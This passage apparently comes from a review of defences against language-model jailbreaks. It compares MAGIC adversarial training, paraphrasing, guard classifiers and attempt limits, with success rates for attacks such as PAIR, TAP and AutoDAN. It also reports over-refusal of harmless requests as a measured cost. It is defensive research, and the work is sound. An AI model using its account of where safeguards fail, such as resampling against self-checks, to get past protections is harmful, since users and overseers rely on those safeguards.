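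The training also helped in 16 languages that it didn't include, where success rates were at most 1.2 points higher than in the languages it did include. The very low rates with wrappers are harder to interpret because the training data contained about 56,000 harmful requests in wrappers. If the test used the same wrappers, the models may only have learned to recognize them. A paraphrase or translation is a much smaller change than a switch from prose to code, so these results don't show how well the training would work on a completely new format.

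The same tests show that a model can resist wrappers by refusing too much. Qwen3.5-27B, without the new training, gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests in wrappers. But it refused 31.1% of harmless requests in wrappers, compared with 3.5% without them. Gemma-4-31B had a better balance, giving harmful answers to 2.0% of harmful requests in wrappers and refusing 13.2% of harmless ones. Strengthening the refusal signal inside a model, as in the role-play study, also tended to make it refuse harmless requests.

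### Training against an adapting attacker

A fixed training set can't include formats that nobody has thought of yet. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two models against each other, one rewriting requests and the other answering them.

The attacking model first learned 20 kinds of rewriting from examples. The team then repeatedly alternated between training the defender and training the attacker, keeping the other model fixed each time. Half the requests were harmful and half harmless. The defender gained reward for safe responses and for refusing harmful requests, and lost reward for refusing harmless ones. The attacker received the opposite reward, plus a small bonus for using the right output format.

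In theory, this contest has an equilibrium in which the defender always responds safely. Let r(a, d) be the defender's reward for giving response d to prompt a, with zero or more meaning "safe". For every prompt, an ideal defender chooses the response d* with the highest reward. If a refusal is always available and never scores below zero, then

r(a, d*) ≥ r(a, refusal) ≥ 0

and the chosen response is safe, whatever the format of the prompt. The proof assumes that the reward correctly identifies safe responses and that training finds the best response to every possible prompt. Real training does neither perfectly.

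Wen and colleagues tested the result on Qwen2.5-7B with several automated attacks, using HarmBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. They compared it with SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the results, and Self-Eval, in which the model checks its own answer. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | No added defence | SmoothLLM | Self-Eval | MAGIC |
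|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 24.1% | 13.4% |
| Token string found by search | 43.9% | 20.0% | 28.8% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 30.6% | 37.2% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 70.3% | 89.1% | 54.7% |

MAGIC had the lowest attack success rate in every row, but the strongest attack still succeeded against it on more than half the requests. In a multi-turn test, where a request counted as answered if any of ten strategies worked, MAGIC lowered the rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

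The team also tested how much the adapting attacker contributed, using disguised requests from a collection called WildJailbreak:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Adapting attacker (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Training without an attacker stopped more harmful answers than MAGIC did, but it also made the model refuse half of the disguised harmless requests. The model still answered 99.6% of plainly worded harmless questions from another test, so it seems to have learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. The adapting attacker mainly helped the model keep answering harmless requests in unusual formats.

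The guard classifier that supplied the rewards also scored this second set of tests, so it could have missed the same failures both times. MAGIC had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B's general abilities, but the 14-billion-parameter version's score on a test of helpful answers fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. MAGIC changes only the model's parameters, so it adds no extra step when someone uses the model, but its training needs more computing power than ordinary safety training.

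### Rewriting the input

Another approach is to convert every prompt to a standard form before it reaches the model. If 100 variants of a request became the same text, an attacker would gain much less from sending them all.

*Depth, Not Breadth* tested a simple version that standardizes characters, converts letters to one case and removes extra spaces. On prompts with random letter changes, all 100 variants of a request were still different afterwards. The paper recommends that developers measure how many variants a method merges before relying on it.

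Paraphrasing could, in principle, turn a poem or a program into a plain question. The study tested a defence that makes five paraphrases of each prompt, has the model answer each one and takes a majority vote. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the jailbreak success rate for single draws by about a third. But over 100 draws, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer fell by only two to four percentage points. The defence worked better on Gemma-2-9B, where that share fell from 97% to 54%.

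Even these results may overstate how well the defence works, because its own judge was given the original request, which a real service would not have. The method also has to generate five paraphrases and five answers for each prompt, which takes a lot of compute.

The MAGIC comparison suggests that small random changes to the prompt help mainly against fragile attacks. Token-string attacks usually fail if a few characters change, and SmoothLLM, which makes such changes, more than halved their success rate. Attacks written in ordinary language are less fragile, and one of them, AutoDAN, succeeded more often with SmoothLLM than without it.

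### Screening requests and answers

A defence can also leave the prompt unchanged and check whether the request or the answer is harmful. *Depth, Not Breadth*, which dates from July 2026, compared four ways to do this. The table gives the number of HarmBench requests, out of 100, that got at least one harmful answer when a persistent attacker had 100 draws for each:

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
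|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 97 | 98 | 95 |
| Model assesses the request as part of its answer | 59 | 12 | 17 | 25 |
| Same model checks its answer separately | 88 | 58 | 97 | – |
| Separate model checks the request | 21 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Guard classifier | 9 | 10 | 9 | – |

On Gemma, the self-check in the second row stopped 99.8% of single draws and the guard classifier stopped 95.6%. With 10,000 draws in total, the self-check let through about 20 harmful answers, spread over 12 requests, while the guard let through about 440, all on the same ten requests. The persistent attacker therefore succeeded on slightly more requests against the self-check, even though a test with one draw per request would have made it look far safer than the guard.

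The self-check is vulnerable because the model makes a new, partly random safety decision each time it answers. When the researchers turned off random sampling, the self-check's losses fell from 12 to zero on Gemma and from 17 to one on Qwen. The separate model always ran without random sampling, and its losses changed much less, from 21 to 17 and from 20 to 16. The researchers therefore recommend screening in a separate step that always gives the same verdict for the same prompt.

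Such a screening step still has to be accurate. On Gemma and Qwen, the separate model failed on more requests than the self-check did. The guard classifier also did much worse against another attack, failing on 57 requests on Llama. The self-check and the guard tended to fail against different attacks, so using both might help, but the team didn't test the full combination. The team also didn't measure over-refusal or the delay that screening adds.

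A separate screen has the advantage that its performance depends less on the model behind it. The separate model blocked 81% to 82% of prompts for all three smaller models, while those models blocked 19% to 74% when they checked their own answers. The self-check was weakest on Llama because Llama turned its assessment into a refusal only 33% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemma and Qwen.

Companies can also train classifiers for particular dangers. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" from a written set of rules about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a treaty category that covers chemical weapons agents and their precursors. A language model generates training examples from these rules, so the company can cover a new subject or format without waiting for real attacks.

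The first generation of these classifiers lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic was particularly interested in universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on many requests, and says the classifiers came close to preventing them. A format wrapper that works on only one request is much less useful to an attacker than one that works on many.

A drawback of these classifiers is that they interrupt users. When one blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a statement from Anthropic that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Those sessions include real attempts at misuse as well as false alarms, so the figure isn't an over-refusal rate. The article says that the cybersecurity and biology filters seem quite sensitive, and that users were already posting harmless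 requests that had triggered them.

### Limits on repeated attempts

Limiting attempts helps most when failures are random. On Gemma, the self-check let through about 20 harmful answers in 100 draws for each of 100 requests, and 12 requests got at least one. With ten draws per request, the expected number of harmful answers falls to about two, so at most about two requests would get one. The guard failed on ten requests, and at least half of them would still get a harmful answer within ten draws because they succeeded about 44% of the time on average.

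Limiting attempts also helps when an attacker tries different wrappers. Neuwinger and colleagues tried ten wrappers on each of 200 requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, before the new safety training, 20% of requests got a harmful answer with the first wrapper, 32% with at least one of the first two, and 60% with at least one of the ten. A limit of two attempts would have prevented almost half of the successes. On Qwen3.5-9B, trying all ten wrappers got a harmful answer to only 4% of requests.

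To enforce such a limit, a service has to recognize the same request in different formats and from different accounts. The monitor described earlier is designed to do this, but it raises some false alarms.

### How deployed systems differ from bare models

Commercial services combine several of these defences. OpenAI lists the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. Some classifiers use the model's internal activations instead of its text, and the safeguards can take other conversations into account. OpenAI is also more cautious with accounts it considers high-risk, so the same prompt may produce different results for two users.

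The model itself has also become harder to jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra attributes the improvement to new training methods and says it also holds over longer tasks. Classifiers may stop some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. The refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't show how many legitimate security questions the model now declines.

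Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that fails on Fable might work on Mythos.

Most controlled studies of format test open-weight models without added safeguards, so their success rates can't predict how often the same formats would work on a commercial service.

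Government testers can sometimes examine the layers of safeguards separately. When the UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. It could also have individual safeguards switched off to see what each one contributed.

The strongest safeguards cover only some subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of requests related to biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore truthfully report strong protection in one area while users post jailbreaks from another. Davies adds that safeguards vary widely between companies.

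Companies and outsiders also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator reported getting useful information on explosives, cybersecurity and other subjects from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this didn't show a jailbreak, because a jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

Anthropic later published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity. Under the definition Anthropic gave SecurityWeek, an answer too vague to help anyone wouldn't be a jailbreak, but a study that counts every non-refusal as a jailbreak would include it.
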